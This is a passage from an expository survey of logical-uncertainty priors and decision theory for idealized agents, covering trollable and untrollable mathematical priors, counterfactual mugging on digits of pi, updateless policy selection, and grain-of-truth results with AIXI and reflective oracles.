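Suppose that the agent gives x a probability of 50% and t a probability of 40%, whether or not x is true. Learning "x implies t" rules out one of the four possible cases, and the agent rescales the other three:

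| Case | Before | After learning "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| x and t | 20% | 28.6% |
| x and not t | 30% | 0% |
| not x and t | 20% | 28.6% |
| neither | 30% | 42.9% |

The probability of x has fallen from 50% to 28.6%. In general, if x is true, the announcement is true only if t is too, and if x is false, the announcement is automatically true. The new odds of x are therefore

P(x and t) / P(not x) = P(t | x) × P(x) / P(not x)

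Since P(t | x) is at most 1/2, the odds fall by at least half.

A suitable t always exists, because provable and refutable sentences are inseparable, meaning that no program can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. If every theorem had a probability above 2/3 given x, every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/3, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the two kinds of sentence by approximating their probabilities. So some theorem t1 has a probability of at most 2/3 given x. By the same argument, some theorem t2 has a probability of at most 2/3 given x and t1 together. The theorem "t1 and t2" then has a probability of at most 4/9 given x. Demski compares the probabilities with 1/2, but a program cannot always tell whether a number is above 1/2 or exactly equal to it, so it is safer to leave a gap between 1/3 and 2/3.

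After the update, the agent's probabilities are still computable and propositionally coherent, so the troll can find another such theorem and repeat the process. If the odds of x start even, ten such theorems lower them to at most 1 to 1,024, a probability below 0.1%.

Something similar can happen to human mathematicians. The axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections, implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size, a result known as the Banach–Tarski paradox. Demski suggests that someone who learns this may reasonably come to doubt the axiom.

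To raise the probability of x, the troll uses the same trick on "not x". It finds a theorem u with a probability of at most 1/2 given "not x" and announces "not x implies u", which at least doubles the odds of x. Twenty such announcements take the odds from 1:1,024 to at least 1,024:1. If PA neither proves nor refutes x, and the agent gives positive probability to everything that PA cannot refute, the probability of x never reaches 0 or 1, so the troll can move it up and down forever.

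An agent that bets on its beliefs will keep losing money if they swing endlessly like this, as Demski points out in *Radical Probabilism* (2020). Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if x is true. The agent will sell the ticket for 0.1 cents when its probability for x is 0.1%, then buy it back for 99.9 cents when the probability reaches 99.9%. It loses almost a dollar on each such swing, whether or not x is true.

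A reader asked whether a prover could prevent this by following every "x implies t" with "not x implies t". In the example in the table, the second announcement rules out the last case and returns the probability of x to exactly 50%. But the two announcements together are equivalent to t, and learning t multiplies the odds of x by P(t | x)/P(t | not x). This ratio may differ from 1, so the pairing doesn't guarantee that the probability of x stays within a narrow range.

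### Agents that mislead themselves

Demski worried less about hostile teachers than about agents that troll themselves. An agent must search for proofs in some order, and a bad order can mislead it just as a troll would. Even an order that favours neither side can produce, by bad luck, a run of theorems that all push a probability the same way.

The trick also works on sentences that PA can prove or refute, until the agent finds the proof or refutation. So the trick is a problem even if it hardly matters what an agent believes about sentences that PA can't settle. For example, an agent that has learned only truths could be 99.9% sure that a program will never halt just before the program halts.

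Updating on "t is provable" rather than on t does not remove the problem. Demski had earlier constructed a computable prior for an agent that updates in this way and trusts proofs, meaning that it accepts "if s is provable, then s is true" for every sentence s. This agent is also trollable, because the troll can repeatedly cut the odds of "PA does not refute x" by at least half. Since the agent believes that x can be true only if PA does not refute it, the probability of x has to fall as well.

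Demski insisted on Bayesian updates because he thought an agent should approve of how it will later change its mind. If it plans to respond to a proof in a way that differs from its current conditional probabilities, it seems to expect its later self to choose badly, and it would want to rewrite itself. An agent protected from trolls in this way would then want to remove the protection. Demski himself questioned this argument in June 2016. An agent often cannot predict what its later self will work out after seeing a proof. It can trust that self's conclusions, and approve of the plans based on them, without knowing in advance what they will be.

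### Predicting the troll

In a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested that the real mistake was to ignore where the information came from. If a person picks coloured balls from a pit at random, a long run of red balls suggests that most of the balls are red, but the same run means much less if the person is known to prefer red. Similarly, an agent that expected a troll to present evidence against x would not need to change its mind when the evidence came. Demski liked the idea but had not found a good way to model it.

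In a May 2016 follow-up, he argued that predicting the troll is not enough. A troll could go through all the theorems of PA in a fixed order, y1, y2, y3, ..., and announce "x implies y1", "x implies y2", and so on. Each announcement multiplies the odds of x by the probability that the agent had given to the new theorem, assuming x and the earlier theorems. If the agent predicts the theorems well, these factors are close to 1, so each announcement lowers the odds of x only slightly.

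But small losses can add up. Suppose that the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The agent is then 99.9% sure of the thousandth theorem before hearing it announced, yet after the announcement the odds of x have fallen by a total factor of 1,001. The agent is safe only if the factors approach 1 fast enough to keep their product above some positive number.

No computable prior can achieve this. The product of the first n factors is P(y1 and … and yn | x). Suppose it levelled off at a positive value. Once the product was close enough to that value, an agent that assumed x and the theorems so far would be at least 90% sure that all the remaining theorems were true. It would therefore give at least 90% to every provable sentence and at most 10% to every refutable one. A program could then use these probabilities to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible.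 So the product falls to zero, and the odds of x fall with it.

Unlike Garrabrant's troll, which has to calculate the agent's probabilities to choose its theorems, this troll needs no information about the agent. The same list of theorems works against every prior the result covers. Even an agent with far more computing power than the troll cannot protect itself by prediction. It can prove all the theorems before the troll announces them, leaving it nothing to update on, but then its safety depends on the order in which it looks for proofs. At the time, nobody knew whether any order was safe.

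The argument assumes that the agent updates only on the truth of each announcement. Someone watching the ball pit also considers which ball the person chose to show, and when. Demski left open whether such side information could help.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found that it could, and Demski presented the solution in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Eisenstat starts from Demski's sampling prior, in which a random process draws sentences and keeps each one consistent with those already kept. He requires only propositional consistency, which a program can check. His new idea was to treat the resulting sequence as the order in which nature reveals truths. If s is the seventh theorem to arrive, the agent updates on "the seventh sentence in the sequence is s", not just on "s is true".

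This prevents the effects of the troll's trick from accumulating. Once the agent knows the first seven sentences, it is uncertain only about what the process will draw from then on. The probability of x is the chance that the process, continuing from those seven sentences, will eventually draw and keep x.

Let w(x) be the chance that a single draw produces x, which is positive for every sentence. As long as the announcements are propositionally consistent with both x and "not x", either could come next. The chance that x comes next is at least w(x), and is usually higher, because the process redraws whenever it gets an inconsistent sentence. The same is true of "not x". Whatever the troll has announced, the probability of an undecided x therefore stays within fixed limits:

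w(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − w(not x)

For example, suppose that x and "not x" each have a 5% chance of being drawn, that ten theorems and their denials each have a 1% chance, and that we can ignore all other sentences. The agent starts by giving x and each of the theorems a probability of 50%, independently of one another. The troll then announces that x implies each of the ten theorems. An agent that updated only on the truth of these announcements would lower the probability of x to 1 in 1,025. Eisenstat's agent gives x a probability of about 26%, which is the chance that the process draws x before it draws "not x" or the denial of a theorem that is still undecided. No further announcements could push this probability below 5% without refuting x.

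A program can calculate this prior's probabilities to any desired accuracy in a predictable time by following the process until x or "not x" turns up. If each draw has a 5% chance of producing x and a 5% chance of producing "not x", the chance of needing more than 200 draws is below 1 in 25,000, even if earlier sentences have ruled out one of the two. The fully coherent version of Demski's prior allows no such estimate.

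### Why the beliefs settle

The proof that each probability converges uses the fact that a finite number of sentences have nearly all the chance of being drawn. Upper and lower bounds on the probability would not be enough, because it could still swing between them forever.

If a sentence x has a 5% chance of being drawn, we can choose a finite collection of sentences that includes x and is so large that the sentences outside it have a total chance of only 0.05%. If the process keeps drawing, x comes up before any outside sentence with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0005), which is just over 99%. When x comes up, the process either keeps or rejects it, so x is settled by then. Outside sentences therefore affect the outcome for x in fewer than 1% of cases.

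The sentences in the collection can be true or false in only finitely many combinations. New theorems can rule out combinations but never restore them, so eventually they stop ruling any out. After that, the probability of x can change by at most one percentage point. A larger collection gives a smaller margin, and the same argument works for any sentence, so every probability converges.

The limits depend only on which theorems arrive, not on their order. If all the theorems of PA eventually arrive, the limits are coherent with PA, even though the agent enforces only propositional consistency. The agent also does not need to know that it is dealing with a troll.

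The proof gives no time by which a given probability will have settled, and no program can calculate one in general, as with other priors that are coherent only in the limit. The prover cannot manipulate the agent forever, but at any time the agent cannot tell how much its probabilities depend on the order of the theorems.

### What the limits do not protect

One reader objected that the prior is still trollable in a weaker sense. The chances of being drawn add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more, and for all the others the guaranteed minimum is smaller than that. If w(x) is about 2^-100, the limits allow a troll to make the agent practically certain that x is false and then practically certain that it is true, although such swings must end eventually.

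The reader was especially troubled that the choice of protected sentences would be arbitrary. For example, an inductive proof covers infinitely many cases that seem essentially the same, but only finitely many of them can have a minimum above any fixed level.

Another criticism is that the prior treats mathematical facts as if a random process were still deciding them, even though the consequences of a set of axioms are fixed before anybody discovers them. Suppose that x could be true in ten mutually exclusive ways and that theorems have ruled out nine, so that x is now equivalent to the tenth. If the process is as likely to draw x as "not x", and as likely to draw the tenth way as its denial, Eisenstat's agent gives x a probability of 50%. It responds as if each announced theorem had only narrowed the choices for later draws. An agent that started with 5% on each of the ten ways and 50%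 on "not x" would now give x about 9%. Mathematicians usually reason more like this second agent. Many doubt that P equals NP, for instance, partly because so many ways in which it could have been true have failed.

For the same reason, the agent learns nothing about the troll. However many one-sided announcements it hears, it expects the next sentence to come from the original distribution, excluding sentences inconsistent with what it has heard. In the ball pit example, it would see a hundred red balls in a row and still not suspect that the person preferred red.

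### Drawing programs to learn patterns

An agent that enforces only propositional consistency also misses patterns that a person would notice. If the agent has seen proofs of all thousand sentences that a program has printed so far, it should come to trust the next one. Demski's original prior had a similar weakness, which *Inductive Coherence* addressed by sampling programs that print lists of sentences. For example, a single program can print all of PA's infinitely many axioms, but no consistent sentence of arithmetic implies them all.

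Appel tried to combine this idea with Eisenstat's in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018). Drawing programs that print endless lists would make the probabilities hard to calculate, because a program that has not yet printed x might still print it later. Appel therefore draws tests, which are programs that read a list of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit. One test might reject any list that contains both "program T prints s" and "not s", which amounts to trusting program T.

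In each round, the process draws a new test and adds it to a pool if the test accepts the list so far. It then draws a sentence s and checks what every test in the pool would do if s or "not s" came next. It discards any test that rejects both or runs out of time. If the remaining tests disagree, the process picks s or "not s" at random, with chances proportional to the total weight of the tests on each side, and discards the tests on the losing side. The process settles every sentence as soon as it draws it, so a program can still predict how long the process will take to reach x or "not x".

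When real theorems replace the random choices, they eliminate the tests that would have rejected those theorems. A test that matches a genuine regularity in mathematics remains, so the agent should gradually come to expect later sentences to follow that regularity. Appel called this plausible but did not prove it.

He also hoped to do without full propositional consistency. Checking it can take exponential time, and a real agent may reasonably be unsure about a complicated formula built from "and", "or" and "not". He proposed a simpler test instead, which rejects a list if it contains s, some sentences, and a statement that those sentences together imply "not s". The agent was supposed to learn this test from experience, like any other test.

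An update to the post describes a flaw in this plan. The process can reach a list that the simpler test will reject whether s or "not s" comes next, because the list already contains a contradiction that the test did not catch earlier. The process then discards the test. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore becomes nearly certain that the rule, which has always held so far, will eventually fail. Appel considered letting the process halt at such points and rescaling the probabilities. He later added that a program could still calculate the rescaled probabilities to any desired accuracy in a predictable time, though his bounds were very loose and he had yet to write up the proof.

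He also found it hard to combine the method with ordinary prediction. The process has to settle every sentence within a predictable number of draws, but a sensible agent may believe that some conjecture will be neither proved nor refuted for an astronomically long time.

Later, in *Radical Probabilism*, Demski accepted that conditioning on the order of observations removes the problem of endless swings, but suspected that all such solutions would be either "really dumb, or uncomputable". By then he preferred to drop the requirement that every change of belief be a Bayesian update.

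## A predictor that bets on an unknown digit of pi

Knowing more mathematics can leave an agent worse off if someone else can predict how it will use that knowledge. The standard example is a bet on a distant digit of pi that the agent has not calculated. A predictor, usually called Omega, calculates the digit. If it is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. The agent knows these rules, and Omega does not pick the digit to its own advantage.

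Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, adapted this case from one with a coin toss, known as counterfactual mugging. (In his version the agent pays when the digit is even.) An agent that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 values the policy of paying at

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

Refusing has an expected value of zero. But once the agent knows that the digit is odd, paying only loses $100, so an agent that decides at that point will refuse. Omega foresees this and gives the agent nothing when the digit is even. Before learning the digit, the agent would sign a binding promise to pay as long as it thought the chance of an even digit was better than 1 in 101.

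### Why the case needs a logical prior

In the coin version, an agent can justify paying by going back to its prior, which assigns probability 1/2 to each side of the coin. This does not work for pi if the prior is coherent, because it then already assigns probability 1 to the correct value of every digit. If the digit is odd, the expected value of paying under such a prior is −$100. To get $4,950, the agent has to act on beliefs that treat the digit as uncertain, even if it has since seen a proof. Those beliefs must still include Omega's rules and the fact that Omega's prediction depends on the agent's policy.

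Nesov rejects the intuition that a coin could have landed either way while a digit of pi could not have been different, and suggests treating the digit's position as the random element. The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and the next is 5, so picking a position at random is much like tossing a coin. But an agent that is unsure only of the position can use a coherent prior. It needs a logical prior when it knows the position but not the digit.

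Omega's task is also harder with a digit. When the digit is even, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been odd. Nesov's Omega finds the parity calculation in the agent's program, replaces its result with "odd", and runs the rest. One reader asked whether the agent should also pay if the bet were about the parity of zero, and how anyone would compute what happens if zero is odd. The answer seems to depend on how Omega edits the program. A reader of another post on the problem commented that an agent that checks the digit for itself would never find an even digit to be odd. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, hold that there is no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals yet.

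The difficulty disappears if Omega leaves the program unchanged and tells it that the digit is odd, provided that the agent cannot check whether this is true. This is because what a program does on a given input is a definite fact.

### Choosing a policy once and for all

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory. An updateless agent never revises the probabilities it uses for decisions. When it receives an observation, it chooses the response to that observation with the highest expected payoff under its original prior. If that prior assigns probability 1/2 to the digit being odd, the best response to observing that it is odd is to pay.

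Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, set out two formal versions. Dai's original theory chooses the best action for each observation separately. His later version chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation:

π* = the policy π that maximises E(utility | the agent follows π)

The expectation E uses the prior. The two versions differ when an agent must coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it is told which occasion it is but doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its prior gives an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, then under the original theory the expected value of red is $4 and that of green is $2, so it presses red. An agent that compares whole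 policies presses green both times.

Demski and colleagues also prove that an agent that chooses whole policies never strictly prefers one in which it rewrites itself, as long as payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour. This isn't guaranteed for an agent that updates, because before learning the digit it would want to turn itself into an agent that pays. They find their proof unsatisfying because it has a single calculation settle every choice in advance, while a real agent has to think afresh as situations arise.

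More important for this problem, Dai acknowledged that he had not explained how his agent's "mathematical intuition subroutine" would assign probabilities to mathematical claims. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests choosing the decision algorithm while the millionth digit of pi still looks like a 50-50 bet, and writing it so that it pays later even when shown a proof of the digit's value. Making that choice still requires sensible beliefs about the rest of the problem.

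### Letting a less informed stage decide

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, takes these beliefs from a logical inductor, which improves its probabilities for mathematical sentences stage by stage. An agent with time for n stages first runs only f(n) of them, where f(n) is much smaller than n, such as log n. The beliefs at this early stage, P_f(n), choose a policy. Here a policy is a program that reads the later beliefs, P_n, and returns an action:

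best policy = the program p that maximises E_f(n)(utility | the agent follows p)

action = best policy(P_n)

With a million stages and logarithms to base 2, the agent chooses its policy using its beliefs at stage 20. Suppose these beliefs are already sensible but working out the digit takes more than 20 stages. Paying then looks worth $4,950, so the agent pays, even though its later beliefs include the digit. It can still use its later knowledge in other problems, because it can choose a policy at stage 20 such as "take whichever option looks best according to my later beliefs". The agent also tries a random policy now and then to learn what each policy leads to.

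The result depends on how fast f grows. If it grows slowly, the agent stays ignorant of more digits and gains from more of these bets, but cruder beliefs choose its policy. If it grows quickly, the agent knows the digit too soon and refuses the bet. Stuart Armstrong asked why the agent should not look for such bets at the very beginning and decide then. Demski replied that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested that the agent use its beliefs at a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use its beliefs at f(n). Martín Soto answered that extra layers give more protection against knowing too much but leave the final choice to even cruder beliefs. Demski himself called the method "a dirty trick" with guarantees only in the limit.

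It also seems to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge, whatever f is, so long as f keeps growing. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent is making one of its random experiments. Staying put is worth 5, crossing safely is worth 10, and being blown up is worth 0. If the early stage had a proof that crossing gives 0, it would choose to stay put. The agent would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if s is provable, then s is true" also proves s. The agent can prove this implication for the claim that crossing gives 0, so it proves the claim itself and never crosses on purpose. Demski had only sketched the argument, and Paul Christiano doubted it would survive a careful check.

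### When the agent can work out the prediction

The same method handles a problem in which computing power seems to hurt the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take one or both of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the "agent simulates predictor" variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can reproduce the whole prediction before choosing.

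Once the agent knows what is in the opaque box, it takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty. The predictor cannot run the agent's full calculation, but it can reason about the agent well enough to foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent of the same design that is too slow to reproduce the prediction treats its own choice as evidence of what the predictor expected, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

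Suppose the predictor has time for g(n) stages, fewer than the agent's n. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can rerun the calculation that selects the agent's policy. At stage f(n) the agent does not yet know the prediction. Demski argues that it will therefore see that different policies lead to different predictions, and will choose to take one box. The agent can later work out the prediction, but this does no harm because it has already chosen its policy.

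The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the opaque box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent should take one box with a probability just above 95%, for an expected payoff of about $1,000,050. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to the probability it assigns, the agent should always take one box. In both cases f(n) has to be small enough for the particular predictor, and a designer may not know how weak a predictor the agent will meet.

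### Paying for the same digit every week

A fixed prior looks worse when the bet is repeated. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case in which Omega comes back every week with the same digit. By the original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first. After two years, the agent has paid $10,400 because of a digit it has known all along to be odd, and it will keep paying forever.

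Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth. He considers a principle he calls eventual learning, under which the agent decides using a prior that lags behind its current knowledge but eventually takes in each fact. The early-stage method follows this principle. If the inductor needs 30 stages to learn the digit and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent stops paying once n passes 2^30, or about a billion. Demski does not insist on the principle, which brings back the original conflict, since an agent that foresaw its own change of mind would want to prevent it.

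Demski reports another approach, from Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor, in which the agent treats hypotheses as parties to a bargain instead of averaging over them with fixed weights. Under such a bargain, the agent might accept losing $100 if the digit is odd to gain $10,000 if it is even, without accepting the same trade an unlimited number of times. The digit bet alone gives the "odd" hypothesis nothing in return, so the trade would have to be part of a wider agreement that benefits both sides. Demski admits that his account of such an agreement is hand-wavy.

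### When the predictor picks the digit

A reader of Nesov's post objected that Omega could look up the digit in advance and reliably extract money. Nesov answered that Omega is not trying to win and offers the bet whatever the digit is. Without that assumption, Omega becomes an adversary that can read the agent's early beliefs and look for digits on which they are wrong.

Take an agent whose early beliefs give every distant digit a 1/2 chance of being odd, and suppose that only one in 200 of the digits Omega picks is even. The agent expects to gain $4,950 a round. Its actual average is

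1/200 × $10,000 − 199/200 × $100 = −$49.50

If Omega picks only odd digits, the agent loses $100 every round. With the original $10,000 reward, Omega has to pick odd digits more than 99% of the time to make a profit. If the reward were $110, the agent would still accept, and Omega would profit by picking odd digits more than 52.4% of the time.

The agent can defend itself by having beliefs about how Omega chooses. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* recommends a prior over the quantity that Omega used. For example, Omega might use the first digit of a huge tower of exponents. By Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit occurs in many collections of numbers, that digit is odd about 61% of the time. Paying is then worth about $3,850.

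Suppose instead that the early beliefs give equal probability to a fair Omega and to one that always picks odd digits, with a new digit each round. After k odd digits in a row, the prior weight of a fair Omega that has produced this run is 2^-k times that of the biased one. The best policy therefore pays in the next round only if

$4,950 × 2^-k > $100

This holds up to k = 5, so the agent pays six times, loses $600, and then refuses to pay until an even digit turns up. This fits Yudkowsky's account of the theory in a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He wrote that updateless agents do learn, in the sense that they react to new information in the way their past selves would have wanted.

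The policy protects the agent only against the adversaries that its prior includes. An Omega that knows the prior can collect the $600 and then pick an even digit while the agent is refusing to pay. Omega owes nothing for that digit, because the agent would not have paid. The even digit rules out the hypothesis that Omega always picks odd digits, so the agent concludes that Omega is fair and pays $100 for every odd digit from then on.

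### Which prior to hold on to

A defender of updateless choice can accept such losses because the same policy gains elsewhere. An agent that refuses every bet of this kind avoids losing $100 but also never receives $10,000. If at least one in fifty of the predictors it meets is fair, always paying makes a profit even if all the others cheat. Demski also sees a trade-off in choosing f, because an agent that wants to gain from bets on easier digits must take "crazier possibilities" seriously.

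But the agent judges the trade-off by its prior, and a broad prior includes many possible worlds. Demski gives the example of a "Lizard World", whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of acting on updated beliefs. Suppose the prior gives this world a 1% chance and the reward is $1,000,000. Under the prior, refusing Omega is then worth $10,000, while paying is worth about $4,900. The agent will therefore refuse on Earth, however certain it becomes that it lives there. So an updateless agent with a broad prior may fail to pay in the problem that motivated the theory.

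Soto argues that no rule can settle, independently of an agent's beliefs, which information its actions should depend on. A reader proposed a simple rule: the agent updates on everything it calculates and on nothing it observes. This agent would pay Omega when the bet depends on a coin toss, but refuse when it depends on a digit the agent has calculated. The reader accepted the loss from refusing because he saw no reason to expect many bets on digits, and his agent would never have a motive to avoid thinking. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation is not sharp, and that other agents might still gain by ignoring it.

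The most accurate prior already gives the right answer about the digit, and an agent that uses it refuses to pay. Demski concludes that choosing a prior for an updateless agent requires a standard other than accuracy, and that people are still working out which prior they would endorse. He compares them to a designer who has narrowed the right prior for a machine to two candidates. The designer would want the machine to find out which one is right and switch to it, rather than stay updateless about the question and split its decisions between them forever.

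## Playing against an opponent who can run the agent's program

Unlike Omega, which gains nothing when the agent loses, an opponent in matching pennies wins whenever the agent loses. The two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the evader wins if they differ. Over many rounds, each player tries to predict the other, because a player who knows the other's next move can win the round.

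An evader who can run a deterministic matcher's program wins every round by playing the opposite of its output, and a matcher who can run a deterministic evader's program wins by copying its output. If both try this, neither gets an answer, because the matcher's program runs the evader's, which runs the matcher's, and so on forever. Both players could toss fair coins instead. In a single round this is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But random play cannot exploit an opponent's habits. A Bayesian agent tries to exploit them by starting with a prior over possible opponents and learning which one it faces.

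### Why the prior leaves out the real opponent

Suppose the matcher believes that the evader always plays the same side. Its best reply is to copy the evader's last move. An evader who expects this should alternate between heads and tails, which the matcher had ruled out. If the matcher now allows for alternation too, its best reply is to watch two moves and continue the pattern. An evader who expected only copying had not allowed for this strategy. The best reply to a list of strategies tends to be more complicated than any strategy on the list.

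Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, prove a general result of this kind for programs that always halt. Each player may pick its program at random before the first round but must then keep it, and its score is its long-run share of wins. Whatever probabilities the evader uses, some finite list of programs, say a million, has a 99% chance of including the one it picks. The matcher can store this list and copy the first program until it loses a round, then copy the second, and so on. If the evader's program is on the list, the matcher loses fewer than a million rounds and wins all the others. But the evader can do the same to any matcher by playing the opposite of each stored program's move. Whichever player knows how the other chooses can win almost every round, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

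A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies that the other players actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this is enough for learning in infinitely repeated games. If every player has such a prior and plays a best reply to its beliefs, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that meets two conditions:

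1. Each player's prior gives positive probability to every strategy in the class.
2. The best reply to that prior is also in the class.

A small class of strategies can contain a best reply to every prior over the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever the prior over the set round, the best reply is to cooperate until the other player's defection seems close enough and then defect, which is also a strategy in the class. Adding tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, means the best reply is no longer in the class.

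In 1997 the economist John Nachbar showed that larger classes run into a contradiction. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate his result. In games like matching pennies, no class of strategies has all of these properties:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
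- **Purity:** for every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that only makes moves to which the randomised one gives a probability above some fixed ε.
- **Consistency:** each player has a nearly best reply in the class.

Suppose the matcher's best reply to its beliefs is a deterministic program R. An evader who always plays the opposite of R's move is using a simple modification of R, so the evader's strategy is in the class and the matcher must learn to predict it. R loses every round against this evader, but a matcher who could predict the evader would match the predicted move instead, which contradicts the assumption that R is a best reply. The argument extends to randomised strategies because purity provides a deterministic substitute that does nearly as well by the player's own beliefs.

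### AIXI against another AIXI

AIXI has a far broader prior, which covers every computable environment. Demski and Garrabrant give the formula for its action in round k, when the last round is m:

a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ_{e_k} … max over a_m of Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ_q 2^-length(q)

Here e_i consists of the observation and the reward r_i that the agent receives in round i. The last sum covers every program q that outputs exactly e_1 to e_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m. The alternating sums and maxima are worked out backwards from the last round.

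In the last round of matching pennies, AIXI adds up the weights of the remaining programs under which heads would win, does the same for tails, and plays the side with the larger total. The deterministic version of weighted majority works the same way. An opponent who could calculate the totals would win the round.

AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can calculate its actions. It is also not one of its own hypotheses, since those are all computable. When two AIXIs play each other, neither prior contains the true environment (a "grain of truth"). Demski and Garrabrant explain that each AIXI still predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, but its probabilities may oscillate forever or be badly calibrated. Existing proofs that AIXI, or a randomised variant of it, chooses good actions all assume that the true environment is in the prior.

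Like the time-limited form of Solomonoff's prior, a computable, time-limited version of AIXI takes longer to run than any of its hypotheses, so those hypotheses also leave out opponents like the agent.

### An oracle that may answer at random

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid the endless simulation by letting all programs consult a shared imaginary device called an oracle. A query specifies a program T, an input x and a number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if T outputs heads on x with a probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. T may consult the same oracle, whereas Turing's oracles answered questions only about weaker machines.

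A program can try to defeat the oracle by asking whether its own probability of outputting heads is above 1/2, then doing the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability y, the program outputs heads with probability 1 − y. Any definite answer would be wrong, because "yes" leads to tails and "no" leads to heads. The only consistent value is y = 1/2, which makes the probability of heads exactly 1/2, where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

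Suppose each player in matching pennies asks whether the other's probability of playing heads is above 1/2. If the answer is "yes", the matcher plays heads and the evader plays tails.

| Evader's probability of heads | Matcher's move | Evader's resulting move | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Heads | Tails | No |
| Below 1/2 | Tails | Heads | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Heads half the time | Heads half the time | Yes |

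In the last row, the matcher's probability must also be 1/2, because otherwise the evader would get a definite answer and play one side every time. The players therefore reach the Nash equilibrium without running each other's programs. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such agents play a Nash equilibrium in general, and that their randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment.

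An opponent with access to the oracle can find the agent's probabilities as accurately as it likes. With ten queries, each halving the range, it can locate a probability to within about one part in a thousand. But the oracle draws each random answer independently, so the opponent cannot find out which answer the agent received. If it could, the opponent would win every round, just as it would against randomised weighted majority if it saw that algorithm's random bits.

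### Bayesian players who learn to randomise

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve the grain-of-truth problem with the class of all programs that can query a given reflective oracle. A weighted mixture of these programs is also in the class. Some of these programs may never halt, but the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or another, consistently for every program that queries it.

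The best reply is in the class too, although finding it takes a trick. A program can estimate the values of heads and tails to any accuracy, but if they are equal it can never confirm this, so it might go on comparing them forever. Leike and colleagues therefore define a program that outputs heads with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2

where V is the expected value of a move on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is "yes". If one move is better, the agent plays it. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, which costs the agent nothing.

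Nachbar's result does not apply to this class because the class lacks purity. With all programs numbered, a strategy can query the oracle in round t for the move program t would make, then play the opposite. If program t is deterministic, its move in round t is one the strategy would never make, so no deterministic program can serve as the substitute that purity requires.

Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young gave another impossibility argument in 2001. If nature adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, the two moves almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and they cannot all predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class excludes payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle's answers about programs that never halt can adjust the players' beliefs until the two moves have exactly equal value.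 This answers the objection, but the randomising then depends on a very finely adjusted oracle.

The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applied to players who know the game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its authors, write that it neither fully stated nor correctly proved this result, and they supply a proof. The players do not have to know that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round eventually play heads and tails about equally often. Players can still exploit an opponent's habits before then, for instance by choosing paper in rock-paper-scissors against someone who has usually played rock.

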